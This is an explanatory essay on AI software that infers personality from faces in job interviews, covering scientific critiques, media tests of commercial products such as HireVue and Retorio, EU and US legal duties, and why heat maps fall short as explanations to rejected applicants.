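Critics call personality prediction from faces physiognomy, as they do the work on sexual orientation. In a law journal article, Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson call such software "physiognomic AI" and argue for local, state and federal bans. Their definition, as reported in *Facing Identity* (2024), covers software that infers or ranks people's character, capabilities or future from their bodies or behaviour. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience and its ethical repercussions*, Birhane and Andrews (2024) argue that the scientific and ethical failings of this research often have the same causes. In their view, a fairness adjustment can't fix the ethical problems if the unsupported inference remains.

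Kachur and colleagues argue that the old physiognomists were wrong to look for meaning in isolated features, and that a network can use the whole face. They propose that face and personality are linked because genes and hormones influence both, other people's reactions to a face may shape its owner's behaviour, and habitual expressions may leave wrinkles. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary* mentions findings that people with more symmetrical faces tend to score higher on extraversion.

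These mechanisms are possible, but the evidence for them is weak. Genes influence both faces and personality, but they may not be the same genes. Eye colour and height, for example, are both heritable, but one can't tell a person's height from their eye colour. Kachur and colleagues themselves describe earlier findings as inconsistent and "hardly replicable", and in the studies they list, correlations for extraversion range from 0.02 to 0.78.

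Some critics concede that a small correlation between faces and personality may exist. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense* accepts that attractive people may receive more attention and become more outgoing as a result. It objects to judging individuals on this basis, and to studies whose groups of photographs differ in lighting, framing or background. The validity figures support the objection to judging individuals, even if every proposed mechanism is real.

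Researchers who predict apparent personality model what observers think of a face, without claiming that the observers are right. This is a legitimate subject for psychology, but it doesn't justify using the scores to choose employees, because a company that does so is treating the impression as a fact about the person.

### Would an interpretable model be enough?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Cynthia Rudin, 2019) argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions rather than try to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, so a simpler one must be wrong for some people, and nobody knows in advance for whom. Rudin adds that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. She also disputes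 that interpretable models are usually less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful in themselves, such as age or the number of previous convictions.

Pixels are not meaningful in this way, and personality regressors have lost much of their accuracy when made interpretable. In the 2017 competition, the system whose calculation people could follow reduced the error by 5%, while the opaque one reduced it by 33%. The glass-box model of 2021 did better, but opaque models produced its inputs. For images, Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. An applicant could then see that the system compared their mouth with a particular person's in the training data, but not why the resemblance should count against them.

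The philosopher Alex John London made a different objection in a 2019 essay on medical AI. He argued that thorough validation matters more than interpretability. Doctors have long used drugs whose mechanisms they didn't understand, because trials had shown that the drugs worked. This is a reasonable argument for a diagnostic system with good trial results, but it doesn't support personality regressors, which have no comparable results.

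Even when a score is invalid, interpretability makes the problem easier to notice. An employer would struggle to defend a written rule that deducts points for raised eyebrows, but the same rule inside a deep network may go unnoticed for years.

### Tests of commercial products

Companies began using automated video interviews before this evidence was available. According to Hickman and colleagues, one vendor had conducted more than a million of them by mid-2019. Guenzel and colleagues note in a 2025 presentation that HireVue, a large American provider, advertised that its video assessments gave "excellent insight" into personality traits and social intelligence.

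In 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission. In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces in its assessments, though it continued to score what applicants said. The company said that visual analysis added little to what its software could predict from language. Facial behaviour likewise had little weight in most of Hickman and colleagues' models.

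In February 2021, journalists at the German public broadcaster Bavarian Broadcasting published a test of another product, software from the Munich company Retorio that estimated the Big Five from a short video. An actress gave the same answers in several outfits, and her scores changed when she wore glasses or a headscarf. Scores also changed when the journalists edited videos to add a picture or a bookshelf behind the speaker, or to change the brightness.

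Retorio replied that such things also influence the assessment in an ordinary interview. That defence is coherent if the product is supposed to reproduce observers' impressions, but then an employer who buys it also gets their reactions to headscarves. If the product is supposed to measure the applicant's personality, the changes are errors, because sitting in front of a bookshelf doesn't make anyone more conscientious.

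The edited backgrounds are stronger evidence than the changes of clothes, because the recorded performance stays exactly the same. When an actress repeats an answer in new clothes, her expression may also change slightly. The test involved only a few people, so it can show that the software is sensitive to irrelevant details, but not how often that sensitivity would change a hiring decision.

More recent tests of face-reading products are smaller. For the McGill article, the writer photographed himself with a neutral expression and then with a smile, keeping the same clothes, background and lighting. When he smiled, a free app changed his personality type from "bear" to "horse" and his temperament from "choleric-melancholic" to "sanguine-phlegmatic". The test covered one person and a consumer app, not a recruitment system. The larger experiments with edited portraits examined general-purpose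 models, but the shifts they found are a reason to repeat the Bavarian test on current interview software.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. Providers have to manage the software's risks, examine its training data for bias, document its accuracy and make human oversight possible. Employers have to tell applicants that they use it. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

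The EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since 2 February 2025, except for medical and safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and this definition doesn't mention personality. A network that outputs only trait scores may therefore fall outside the ban. A glass-box model that calculates the same traits from estimated pleasantness and excitement probably falls within it, even though its design is more transparent. Software may detect a smile as long as it doesn't infer an emotion from it.

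Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The employer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The rules that define high-risk systems have been postponed but Article 86 has not, so its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

Applicants in the EU already have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation if a decision is fully automated. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

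The United States has no comparable federal law, but several states regulate parts of the process:

- Illinois has required employers since 2020 to tell applicants before a video interview that AI will analyse it, to explain how the AI works and which general characteristics it evaluates, and to obtain consent. Since January 2026, the state's civil rights law has also prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.
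- Maryland has required consent since 2020 before an employer uses facial recognition to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview.
- California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. They warn that software which measures facial expressions or tone of voice may discriminate, for instance against people with disabilities.

### What a heat map can contribute

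Suppose Anna, who scored 0.62 against a threshold of 0.70, asks why she was rejected, and the employer sends her a heat map with a bright spot on her mouth. Article 86 is about what role the score played, whether a person reviewed it and what else counted, and the map shows none of these. It also doesn't show whether her mouth raised or lowered the score, or whether the network responded to her smile or her lipstick. It doesn't meet the standard suggested by the Court of Justice either, because it doesn't show what would have led to a different result.

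An edited video would come closer, because the employer could tell Anna that a broader smile would have raised her score to 0.66, which is still below the threshold. That would be a meaningful explanation of the procedure, but she would probably ask what smiling has to do with the job, and the employer would need evidence of validity to answer her.

Heat maps are more useful to developers testing a system before they sell it. If the bright spots often fall on headscarves, hearing aids or bookshelves, the developers know what to edit next in the test images. An applicant's lawyer might also want to see these maps. The absence of such spots proves much less, because a map can't reveal a cue spread over the whole face, such as age or skin colour.

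Discrimination law mostly concerns outcomes, which a heat map doesn't record. To check them, an employer has to compare how often the system rejects people from different groups and how often it is wrong about them. A system could reject older women twice as often as younger women and still highlight the mouth in the heat maps for both groups.
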